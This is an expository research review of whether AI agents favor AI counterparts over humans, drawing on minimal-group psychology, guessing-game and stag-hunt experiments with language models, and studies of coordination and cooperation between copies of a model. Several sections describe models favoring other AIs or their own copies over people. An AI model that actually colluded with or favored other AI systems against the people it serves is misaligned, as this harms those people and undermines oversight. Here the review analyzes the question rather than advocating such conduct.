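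| Column | Kandinsky member gets | Klee member gets | Kandinsky lead | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 8 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| 13 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

A participant who wanted the most money for the Kandinsky group would choose column 1, which also pays out the most in total. Someone who wanted the Kandinsky group to have the largest lead over the Klee group would choose column 13, and someone who wanted equality would choose column 7. The average choice fell between columns 7 and 8. The Kandinsky member therefore got 6 or 7 less than in column 1, apparently so that the Klee member wouldn't get more.

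Brown calls this a strategy of maximizing the difference between groups, but the average choice is much closer to equality than to the largest lead. Participants also saw each table with the groups swapped, so the researchers could check whether the choices depended on group membership. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) concludes from this line of research that fairness strongly influenced participants, but that they cared more about their group's lead than about its total.

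The basic result has held up well. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe a 2025 study that found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though it was stronger in some than in others.

### Identity or expected repayment

Psychologists disagree about why people favor a meaningless group. Tajfel and Turner explain it by social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their group to compare well with others. In these experiments, the groups could compare only money, which would explain why participants gave some up to keep their group from falling behind. Another proposed explanation is that people favor their group because they want to be repaid. In another experiment, people divided money between themselves and one other person, and they kept less when the other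 person was in their group. A wish for repayment doesn't obviously explain why they kept less, though it could if they expected groupmates to be equally generous.

The rival explanation is that people expect members of their group to look after one another. Participants couldn't pay themselves, but they knew that the others were dividing money too, so favoring groupmates might have seemed like a way to earn favors in return. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*. They argue that the setup made this strategy seem workable when it wasn't. When participants' own rewards no longer depended on the others, the favoritism disappeared.

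Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined evidence from many experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014). Overall, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. The difference was 0.19 when the recipient could not affect the giver's payoff, and 0.42 when each person's payoff depended on the other. It was also larger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did. Both patterns would be expected if people favor their own group because they expect repayment. But the 0.19 difference without any dependence suggests expected repayment isn't the whole explanation.

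In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi repeated Karp and colleagues' experiment with more lifelike groups, whose members interacted. Favoritism appeared even when control over rewards was one-way, and they concluded that the results were inconsistent with both theories.

### The group analogy, step by step

For an agent that favors AI counterparts, the argument would be:

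1. The agent represents itself as a member of the group "AI".
2. It values that group's standing, or expects other members to repay it.
3. It therefore gives other AIs more than it gives people.

The first premise has partial support, since a stated identity can change a model's choices. But one line in the prompt was enough to do this. In Tajfel and Turner's theory, a label assigned by someone else isn't enough, and people must have made the membership part of how they see themselves.

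No direct evidence shows that models value a group's standing in the way the second premise requires, and expected repayment doesn't explain the results well. The label had its largest effect when Chen's agents could keep none of the points they divided, whereas people in the experiment by Karp and colleagues stopped favoring their group when they had nothing to gain from the others. The comparison is imperfect, because Chen's prompt ruled out gains from those points but not other gains.

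People and models may also differ in how they show group bias. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that people's bias comes from cooperating more with their own group, not from treating outsiders worse. In the color test by Soffer and colleagues and in Lee's simulation with the Falcon model, the labels mainly led models to treat outsiders worse.

Hu and colleagues found a simpler source of group bias that requires no self-image. They had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human-written web text, the figures were 68% and 69%. When they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on posts by American political partisans, both biases increased sharply. Removing positive posts about the writer's own side and negative posts about the other side before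 training kept the biases close to their original levels or lower.

So models can learn to speak well of "us" from their training text, but "us" in that text means people. For example, one GPT-2 model produced the sentence "We are a group of talented young people". Something else would have to lead a model to apply this pattern to machines.

An agent that favors AIs may be responding more to the word "AI" than to its own membership in the group. Hong and Ratner (2021) found in *Minimal but Not Meaningless* that people responded to the names of groups that were supposed to be meaningless. When the groups were people who had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots, both the group's name and the participant's own membership affected how participants divided resources. When the groups were based on a preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky, only membership affected the division.

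Researchers could separate the two effects in models by changing what the agent is told about itself. Suppose an agent gives an AI 4 points more than a human when told that it is an AI, and 2 points more when told that it is human. Then:

effect of the word "AI" = (4 + 2) / 2 = 3

effect of membership = (4 − 2) / 2 = 1

Most of this agent's favoritism would come from what it associates with AI, and only 1 point from belonging to the group.

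### Having the mechanism or imitating it

A model might show a human bias because it has a mechanism that works like the human one, or because it imitates the biased people described in its training text. The bias does the same harm either way, but the two explanations predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations. A working mechanism should produce the bias wherever its conditions are met, while imitation should produce it mainly in situations that resemble the training text.

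Critics raised a similar objection to Tajfel's experiments, suggesting that participants favored their own group because they thought the experimenter expected it. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that some of those didn't act on it. That reply is much weaker for language models, whose training text probably includes many accounts of the Klee and Kandinsky experiments and their results.

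Chen addresses this objection, which Barrie and Törnberg had raised about group behavior in models generally. In Chen's experiments, agents favored the other group after watching their own group do so, which an agent reciting the textbook result would not do. This is good evidence against simple recitation, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of imitation, because an agent can continue a pattern it has just seen in the prompt without caring about any group. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also note that studies of humans report a weaker bias after reminders about equality, so a model could have learned from those studies that norms matter.

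Other results from Chen are more informative because the models departed from published psychology findings. People often judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than one from outside. Several OpenAI models did the reverse, giving the cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than the outsider. Social identity theory also predicts that members of a low-status group will leave for a better one if they can. When Chen offered agents in the poorest group a free move, they took it at most 8% of the time. A model that was reciting psychology, or one that fully shared the human mechanism, should have matched the literature in both cases.

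Rephrasing Chen's prompt also changed the effect of a group label by 3 to 5 points out of 10 when agents lost nothing by giving, but the effect stayed small under every wording when agents could keep points. The large effects seen without that option may therefore depend on cues that make the task look like a familiar experiment, although Chen did not test that directly.

A direct test would compare the original experiment with a disguised version. The first version would use the Klee and Kandinsky groups, code numbers and Tajfel's original table. The second would keep the same payoffs but have an agent divide repair hours between two delivery vans, one of which has the same randomly assigned route color as the agent. A bias that appeared only in the first version would suggest that the model was reciting the published result. If the bias were equally strong in both, the model would not be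 just reciting, though it might still be imitating human loyalty in general.

For fluency, the colors used by Reber and Schwarz allow an even simpler test. Researchers could give a model the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" as plain text, with a note that it was printed in either dark blue or pale yellow. The sentence's tokens are the same in both cases, so the color can't make it easier to process. If the model still rated the blue version as more likely to be true, it would probably be imitating what it had read about people.

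Imitation of human taste is a less likely explanation for the models' choice of machine-written advertisements, because the human raters in that experiment preferred the human-written ones.

Distinguishing a real group mechanism from a general imitation of human loyalty would be harder, because both could produce favoritism in unfamiliar settings. Researchers would need to find the pattern of internal activity that marks a counterpart as belonging to the agent's own group, suppress it, and see whether the favoritism disappears. Ackerman and colleagues did something similar for claims of authorship. If suppressing a single pattern removed favoritism toward color groups, model families, and AIs, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism. If each kind of favoritism depended on a different pattern, the models would more likely have learned several separate habits.

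## Beliefs about how rational the counterpart is

An agent with no group loyalty, real or imitated, could still treat AI and human counterparts differently because it expects them to act differently, as in the earlier game of "safe" and "joint". The stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, has the same structure. Two hunters each choose whether to join a stag hunt or hunt smaller prey alone. If both join, each gets 4 points. A hunter who joins while the other goes alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes alone always gets 3.

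If an agent thinks its partner will join the hunt with probability p, joining earns it 4p points on average, which is more than the 3 points from not joining only when p is above 0.75. An agent that puts p at 0.8 for AI partners (3.2 points on average) and 0.6 for humans (2.4 points) therefore joins the hunt with an AI partner but not with a human one, even though it cares only about its own points.

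A liking for AIs could produce the same choices. Suppose another agent thinks that both partners will join with probability 0.6, but values each point its partner earns at w points of its own. If the partner goes alone, the agent's choice makes no difference to it. If the partner joins, the agent's joining gives it 4 points instead of 0. Joining is therefore better when:

4p(1 + w) > 3

With p at 0.6, w must be above 0.25. An agent with a w of 0.3 for AIs and 0 for humans would behave like the first agent, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether p or w differs.

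The stag hunt is also a poor test of beliefs about a counterpart's rationality, because two perfectly rational hunters would both hunt alone if each expected the other to do so. To test these beliefs, researchers need a game in which better reasoning leads to a different move.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far should guess 22, and one who expects them all to guess 22 should guess 15. Economists number these steps as levels of reasoning, with random guessing as level 0:

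guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses shrink toward 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can gain by changing their own guess, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

People usually stop after a step or two of reasoning. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10. A player that can work out the whole sequence should still guess about 20 if it expects the others to average 30, so its guess reflects how it thinks they will play.

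A lower guess against AI opponents doesn't help them, because the player is trying to beat them. An agent that wanted its opponents to win could guess 100. Expecting more of AIs leads to cooperation in the stag hunt but tougher play in the guessing game, whereas in-group favoritism should help AI counterparts in both.

### What 28 models guessed

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model guessed 50 times under each description, for 4,200 guesses in all.

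Kim counts 21 of the 28 models (75%) as distinguishing between opponents. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished less, with medians of 20 against humans and 9 against other AIs. GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 against everyone. Two Gemini 2.0 models also guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim left them out because they guessed higher against "AI models like you" than against other AIs. With them, 23 models distinguished humans from AIs.

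Kim calls this ability to adjust to the opponent self-awareness, and concludes that models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. But a model can guess lower against AIs just because it believes AIs are more rational, without having any idea of itself. Kim's introduction makes the same distinction and calls this belief a general stereotype. Kim doesn't apply the distinction when classifying models, because a model can count as self-aware even if the words "like you" don't change its guess.

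Across the 21 models, replacing "humans" with "other AI models" lowered the median guess by an average of 15.6 points, but adding "like you" lowered it by only another 1.2. With "like you" added, the median stayed the same in 13 models, but 12 of these were already at 0, the lowest possible guess. Mean guesses fell slightly in 20 of the 21. Models might just take "like you" to mean that their opponents are recent and capable, whereas "other AI models" could include weak ones. Researchers could check this by describing the opponents as "the most capable AI models". If guesses fell by as much, self-awareness wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

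Some models may also have recited the textbook answer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions of famous games from their training text instead of working them out. Results from the two-player version support this suspicion. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 can't lose against any opponent, but none of the five models Alekseenko and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, identified this. Recitation alone can't explain Kim's results, though, because it doesn't explain why a model gives the textbook answer against AIs and a different one against people.

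If models guess low against AIs because they believe AIs reason well, they should also guess low against people who reason well, and they seem to. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* summarizes experiments by Alekseenko and colleagues in which the prompt described different groups of human opponents. Models guessed close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher against first-year undergraduates. Loyalty to AIs can't explain this difference, because all the opponents were human. But without AI opponents, the experiments can't show whether models would guess as low against people who reason well as they do against AIs.

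### People also guess lower against AI

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game in groups of three for a £3 prize. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the chatbots. The students presumably feel no loyalty to chatbots, and their lower guesses are not evidence of machine self-awareness.

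Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six said they expected the models to be able to reason their way to 0. Four mentioned cooperation, because the players would share the prize if they all guessed the same number. A lower guess can therefore reflect expectations about the models' motives as well as their reasoning.

The students always played against people first, so some of the drop may come from having had more time to think about the game. Without the one session in which the human version came at the very start, the difference shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

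The students were also wrong about the chatbots, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50. The best reply to two guesses of 50 is about 29, which is what the students guessed on average against people. But the mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning. Even if a student guessed 0, the average was 33 and the target was 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, and people can easily keep a false belief about AI when they still win by acting on it.

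Other evidence on people is mixed. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, found that people whose rivals had AI advice overestimated the AI and so reasoned at higher levels. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and found that people treated language models much like human competitors. The results may differ because Colonel Blotto has no single equilibrium move like guessing 0, so a player who expects a more rational opponent has no obvious way to adjust.

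### Whether models are right about people

Alekseenko and colleagues had five models replay 16 guessing experiments that researchers had run with people. They concluded that models expect more sophisticated opponents than human players do. HSE University adds that the models often lost by playing "too smart".

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that the models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. If people average 37, the best guess under the two-thirds rule is about 25, so the models were about 7 points too low, even though they guessed 19 points lower than people did. A guess of 18 implies that they expected people to average about 27.

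Whether a model overestimates how rational people are depends a good deal on which people it faces. Kim's models typically guessed 20 against humans, which implies an expected average of 30. That would be too low for players who average 37, but almost exactly right for the students in Edinburgh, who averaged 29.

Models may overestimate one another too. If all 28 of Kim's models had played together, each making its average guess against "other AI models", the average would have been 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. The models that guessed 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 5.25. Their expectation of the other players would be more accurate in a group without older models, since the newest ones mostly guessed close to 0.

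In the 2026 Blotto tournaments, people outperformed the language models. Dagaev and colleagues found that sophisticated reasoning helped only at the right depth, and that deeper reasoning had no clear advantage over primitive strategies. An agent that overestimates how deeply people reason can therefore lose to them.

### Reading beliefs directly

All these estimates infer a model's belief from its move, which is valid only if models act on their beliefs. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this with four models and four games, three adapted from well-known games and one newly designed. The payoffs made each level of reasoning lead to a different move. A separate model, which saw neither the opponent's description nor the player's final choice, then read each player's written reasoning and extracted the move that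 player expected from its opponent.

When the prompt conveyed how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models' moves closely matched their expectations at nearly every level up to ten. A model's move is therefore good evidence of what it expects in that setting. The match sometimes failed when the models had to infer the level from the opponent's past moves. Against opponents who didn't reason strategically at all, the models described the opponent correctly but played as if it reasoned several steps deeper than it did. A guess that seems to show a model overestimating how deeply people reason could come from the same mistake.

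Other work also finds an imperfect link between a model's beliefs and its actions. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that a model's belief about its opponent was correlated with its final action, and that the model played worse when it misidentified the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that a model's choice also depended on whether the best action was labeled "A" or "B".

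None of these three experiments compared opponents labeled "human" and "AI". In a direct follow-up to Kim, researchers could ask a model to forecast the average guess of each group before making its own guess. They could then check its forecast for humans against recorded human guesses, such as those used in the *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests. If the forecasts for the two groups differed and the model's guesses followed them, beliefs would explain the gap.

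### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat equally good applicants from two groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, the employer would give something up to avoid one group, even knowing that its members work just as well. In statistical discrimination, the employer doesn't dislike either group but can't observe how well each applicant works, so it uses group membership as a clue. The clue may be misleading, and a good applicant from the disfavored group loses out either way.

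In the stag hunt, a taste for AIs corresponds to a higher w, and statistical discrimination corresponds to a higher p. Kim's results look like statistical discrimination, because a player has no reason to lower its guess just because it likes its opponents. Earlier experiments in which agents divided points came closer to testing taste, since the recipients made no move that the agents had to predict.

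People sometimes show a preference against machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Their expectations therefore can't explain the difference.

### Supplying a track record

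The standard way to separate the two is to give the decision-maker better information about the individual. An employer who discriminates only statistically should stop once they have seen each applicant's work.

The record has to be long enough. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt starts with a p of 0.6 for humans and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed hunts. If a particular human has joined nine of ten hunts, the new estimate is:

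(6 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.75

This estimate only reaches the threshold, so the agent gains nothing by joining. With 18 of 20 hunts, the estimate is 24/30, or 0.8, and the agent should join. An identity effect can therefore persist when the record is short, even if the agent has no preference for AIs.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a test of this kind with predictors instead of opponents. For tasks such as diagnosing heart disease, a model received ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. It then bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. The expert was 90% accurate and the algorithm 50% in half of the trials, and the reverse in the other half.

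The researchers tested eight models in mid-2024 and six newer ones in January 2026. For a typical task, their regressions imply these chances of betting on the better predictor:

| Models | Better predictor is human | Better predictor is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet on the algorithm even when the human was far more accurate. When both predictors were algorithms, models showed no consistent preference for either, so the labels probably caused the effect. Most of the gap is gone in the newer models, and the rest is just short of statistical significance.

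The 2024 models may have preferred algorithms, or they may have been bad at counting correct predictions and fallen back on what the labels suggested. The second explanation fits better, because the gap shrank as models got better at reading the record. The newer models could still have a weak preference, since choosing between nine correct predictions and five is easy. Giving the human and the algorithm equally good records would be a stricter test, because then even a slight preference could decide the bet.

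In 2024, Bo and colleagues asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, without showing them any track record. All eight rated human experts as more trustworthy, by 5 to 31 points out of 100, and they trusted an "LLM agent" even less than an "algorithm". Relying on these ratings would have given the wrong answer about whom the models trusted, so a forecast of specific moves is better evidence of a belief than a general rating of trust.

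In games, a record of the opponent's past moves is useful only if the model can learn from it. Zhang and Sarkar also gave their models 30 of the opponent's past moves in place of a description. Even when those moves were consistent enough to reveal the opponent's level, the models chose the right move in 80% to 91% of trials in one game but in under 3% in another. If an identity effect persisted in that second game even when the model had a record, the reason could be a failure to learn from the record rather than a preference for one kind of counterpart.

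Letting the players build up a record themselves creates another problem, because their expectations can affect how the opponent plays. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, against each of three opponents. The participants thought they were facing a person, a rule-based program and a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo. The stated identity still affected how much they cooperated. However, GPT-4 Turbo responded to how each person played, so someone who started out suspicious of one opponent may have provoked the behavior they expected. The result therefore doesn't establish that experience failed to correct their expectations.

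The cleanest version tells the agent what its counterparts will do, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. In the guessing game, the prompt could state that the other players' guesses average 30, and call those players humans in one condition and AIs in the other. With many players, the best guess is about 20 in both conditions. In the stag hunt, the prompt could state that the partner joins 70% of the time. Joining then earns 2.8 points on average, less than the 3 points for going alone, so an agent that joined the AI but not the human would give up points for the AI's benefit.

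## Shared conventions between copies of a model

Better reasoning leads to a better move in the guessing game, but in some other games no move is better in itself. For example, two people who lose each other in a city must each pick a place to wait, and dozens of places would do as long as both pick the same one. An agent that cares only about winning such a game has a reason to want a copy of itself as a partner, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

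### Focal points and conventions

Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. A player who picks at random wins 1% of the time. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n options no strategy can guarantee a better chance than 1/n. People still do far better. They often choose 1, 50 or 100, according to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026).

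The economist Thomas Schelling explained this kind of success in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two players win if both call heads or both call tails, and most people call heads. The payoffs are the same for both sides, but heads stands out a little and each player can expect the other to notice, which makes heads a focal point. Without the names "heads" and "tails", the players would have no basis for choosing the same side.

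The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). In simplified form, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention of a group if:

1. nearly everyone in the group acts that way;
2. everyone expects the others to do so;
3. everyone prefers to act that way as long as the others do;
4. some other way would also have worked, and everyone would have preferred it if the others had followed it;
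5. all of this is common knowledge in the group.

Driving on the right is the usual example, since driving on the left works equally well.

Copies of a model can share a habit without sharing a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) repeats an example from animal research in which every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source. The landscape explains this, and no animal needs to care what the others do. Similarly, when two copies of a model both answer "blue" to a question about colors, they may match because training made that answer likely for each, without either having any expectation about the other.

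### The matching calculation

Suppose a model picks among three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person picks among them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chance that two players match is the chance that both pick the first option, plus the chance that both pick the second, plus the chance that both pick the third:

two copies: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

model and person: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.37

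If a match is worth 10 points, the model earns 5.4 points on average with a copy and 3.7 with the person. An agent that wants points should therefore choose the copy even if it has no liking for copies, and should sacrifice up to 1.7 points to do so. The person should also prefer the model as a partner, because two people would match only 34% of the time, compared with 37% for a person and the model.

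The agent can also widen the gap by playing deliberately. If it always picked the first option, it would match an ordinary copy 70% of the time and the person 40% of the time. If both copies did this, they would match every time.

### How often models match

Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States and 16 models from 2025 or earlier 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a color, a city or a car manufacturer. One group of players only had to give a valid answer, a second had to give the same answer as an unseen partner of their own kind, and a third had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

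| Pair | No goal (%) | Told to match (%) | Told to differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |
| Two copies of a model | 58 | 72 | 27 |

Much of the copies' success comes from shared habit, because they already matched 58% of the time when they had no reason to. But the models also changed their answers when they had to match. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they had no goal and 78.8% when they had to match. In their written reasoning, they also wrote far more about what a partner would choose or which answer stood out.

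Trying to match didn't always help. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same answer 89% of the time when they had no goal and 79% when they tried to match. Deliberation may have led some copies away from an answer they would otherwise have shared.

The experiment did not pair models with people, but the published answers can be used to estimate how often they would match. When the task was to match a partner, 98% of the models' answers for a car manufacturer were Toyota and 2% were Ford. Among people, 47% said Ford and 23% said Toyota. A model and a person would therefore match about 23% of the time (0.98 × 0.23 + 0.02 × 0.47). The same calculation for all 12 questions, using each group's five most common answers, gives an average of about 30%, which is close to the rate for two people and less than half the rate for two copies of a model.

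These figures assume that neither side adjusts to the other. A model that always gave people's most common answer would match them about 49% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was "another person", and others that it was an identical copy. Neither message changed the match rate by more than 2 percentage points. However, they measured matches between two copies given the same message. Both copies could have switched from Toyota to Ford without changing that rate, so the result doesn't show whether models adapt to people.

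The models matched almost as well when they did not know they were playing a copy, which counts against group membership as the explanation for the copies' success.

### When models coordinate badly

Models lose their advantage when the focal point depends on culture. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had tried on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

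More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, which doesn't help it match a partner whose list is in a different order. The models did much better, matching or outperforming people, when asked to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to humans. They evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

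The models also did well with people when the cue was easy to see. In another game, two players divide disks on a board, and both lose points for any disk they assign differently. One natural solution is to give each disk to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with recorded choices by students. The students' side earned an average of 32.0 points with gpt-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller gpt-oss-20B. The two models earned about 28.5 points each, so the larger one coordinated better with people without lowering its own score.

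Coordination is harder when the players want different outcomes. In the game known as Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match, but each has a favorite option. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which matching on A pays 10 points to one player and 7 to the other, matching on B reverses these amounts, and a mismatch pays nothing. Being alike can hurt here. If two copies each insist on their own favorite with probability q, they match with probability:

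2q(1 − q)

Suppose two copies of a model prefer different options, A and B, and each independently insists on its own favorite with probability q. They choose the same option with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than half and is only 18% at q = 0.9. A partner that always gave way would match such an agent 90% of the time. To do well together, copies need a rule that doesn't depend on whose favorite is whose, such as always choosing A or taking turns.

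Teo lists a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues that fits this pattern, in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than people at this game. The 2026 study adds a version with the payoffs swapped, which helps show why a model chooses as it does. A model that always chooses the option with the higher payoff for itself should switch options when the payoffs are swapped, while one with a habit of choosing A should not.

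### Conventions that form through play

Copies can also develop a convention that none of them started with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. A match raised both agents' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but the prompt didn't mention a larger group or describe the partner. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent every time, so agents couldn't coordinate by always picking the first letter.

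In three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about the 15th round, counting a round as a couple of encounters per agent. The fourth, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Different runs of the same model could end on different letters, as one would expect of a convention rather than a fixed habit. But with the full alphabet, every population settled on "A", because individual agents already chose it overwhelmingly.

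Some letters became the shared convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no significant preference at the start. The 2024 preprint by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli traces how this happened in Llama 3.1 70B with only two letters, Q and M. On its first turn, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. But after two mismatches in a row, it didn't treat the two letters alike, and by its third turn it chose M 56.3% of the time, a lead that later encounters reinforced.

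The agents also abandoned a convention when the researchers added enough agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to make the rest of the population switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Agents that follow their partners this readily are not loyal to a group's custom.

Group size affects which convention agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the same game with pairs of words and four models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To simulate very large groups, they recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. In their 2025 preprint, GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs in the smallest of four groups, and in 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups got larger.

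The preprint explains this with an equation for an extremely large population:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sum, over all pairs of memories, counts those that arrive at it. The equation has no random term. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can make either word win, but in a large group the luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents.

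A population that always settles on the same word is a borderline case of convention. It would fail Anagnou and Salge's test, which requires that similar groups could actually arrive at different regularities. Lewis's definition is more lenient and requires only that another word would have worked if everyone had used it.

Differences between models matter more to an agent choosing a partner. Given the words "her" and "his", the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. A Qwen agent and a Llama agent from these populations would fail to match even though both are AIs. Each population ran on a single model, so these experiments give an agent reason to favor partners with the same model or the same history, but not machines in general.

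### Cooperating with an exact copy

Copies might also treat each other differently in games where matching isn't the aim. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which two players get 10 points in each of 20 rounds and put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players split it evenly. A player's points for the round are:

(10 − own contribution) + 0.8 × (both contributions)

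A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, so each player always earns more by keeping everything. Yet if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes. The players don't need a focal point here because they aren't choosing among equally good options.

An agent could still reason that it should contribute when playing with a copy. If the copy is the same model with the same prompt and no randomness, it must give the same answer. When the choice is all or nothing, each player therefore gets 16 points if both contribute and 10 if neither does.

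The objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Whatever the copy contributes, the agent gets 2 more points by keeping its own 10. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. The argument for contributing comes from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect on learning that the agent did it. An evidential theorist can reply that the extra 2 points are never available, because an agent that keeps its points has a copy that does too. A causal theorist can grant this and say that the agent was unlucky to have a copy that kept its points, but was still right to keep its own.

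The evidential argument can also hold when the partner is an imperfect copy. If the partner makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is, contributing everything earns 8 + 8r on average and keeping everything earns 18 − 8r, so contributing is better when r is above 0.625.

A high match rate between copies does not by itself give an agent a reason to contribute. Suppose a model contributes 85% of the time, and each copy makes its own random draw. Two copies will make the same choice about 75% of the time, but the copy's chance of contributing is 85% whatever the agent draws. If the agent already knows that figure, it learns nothing new about the copy from its own choice, and even an evidential theorist should keep the points. The argument for contributing works if the copies choose without randomness, or if the agent is unsure how its model tends to behave and learns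 about it from its own decision.

### What models do when told they face themselves

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also gave each model an instruction to put collective welfare first, an instruction to maximize its own points, or a neutral instruction. In a second study, they reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The table shows how giving the opponent the model's own name changed the model's average contribution per round when both players had the same instruction.

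| Model | Collective, study 1 | Selfish, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
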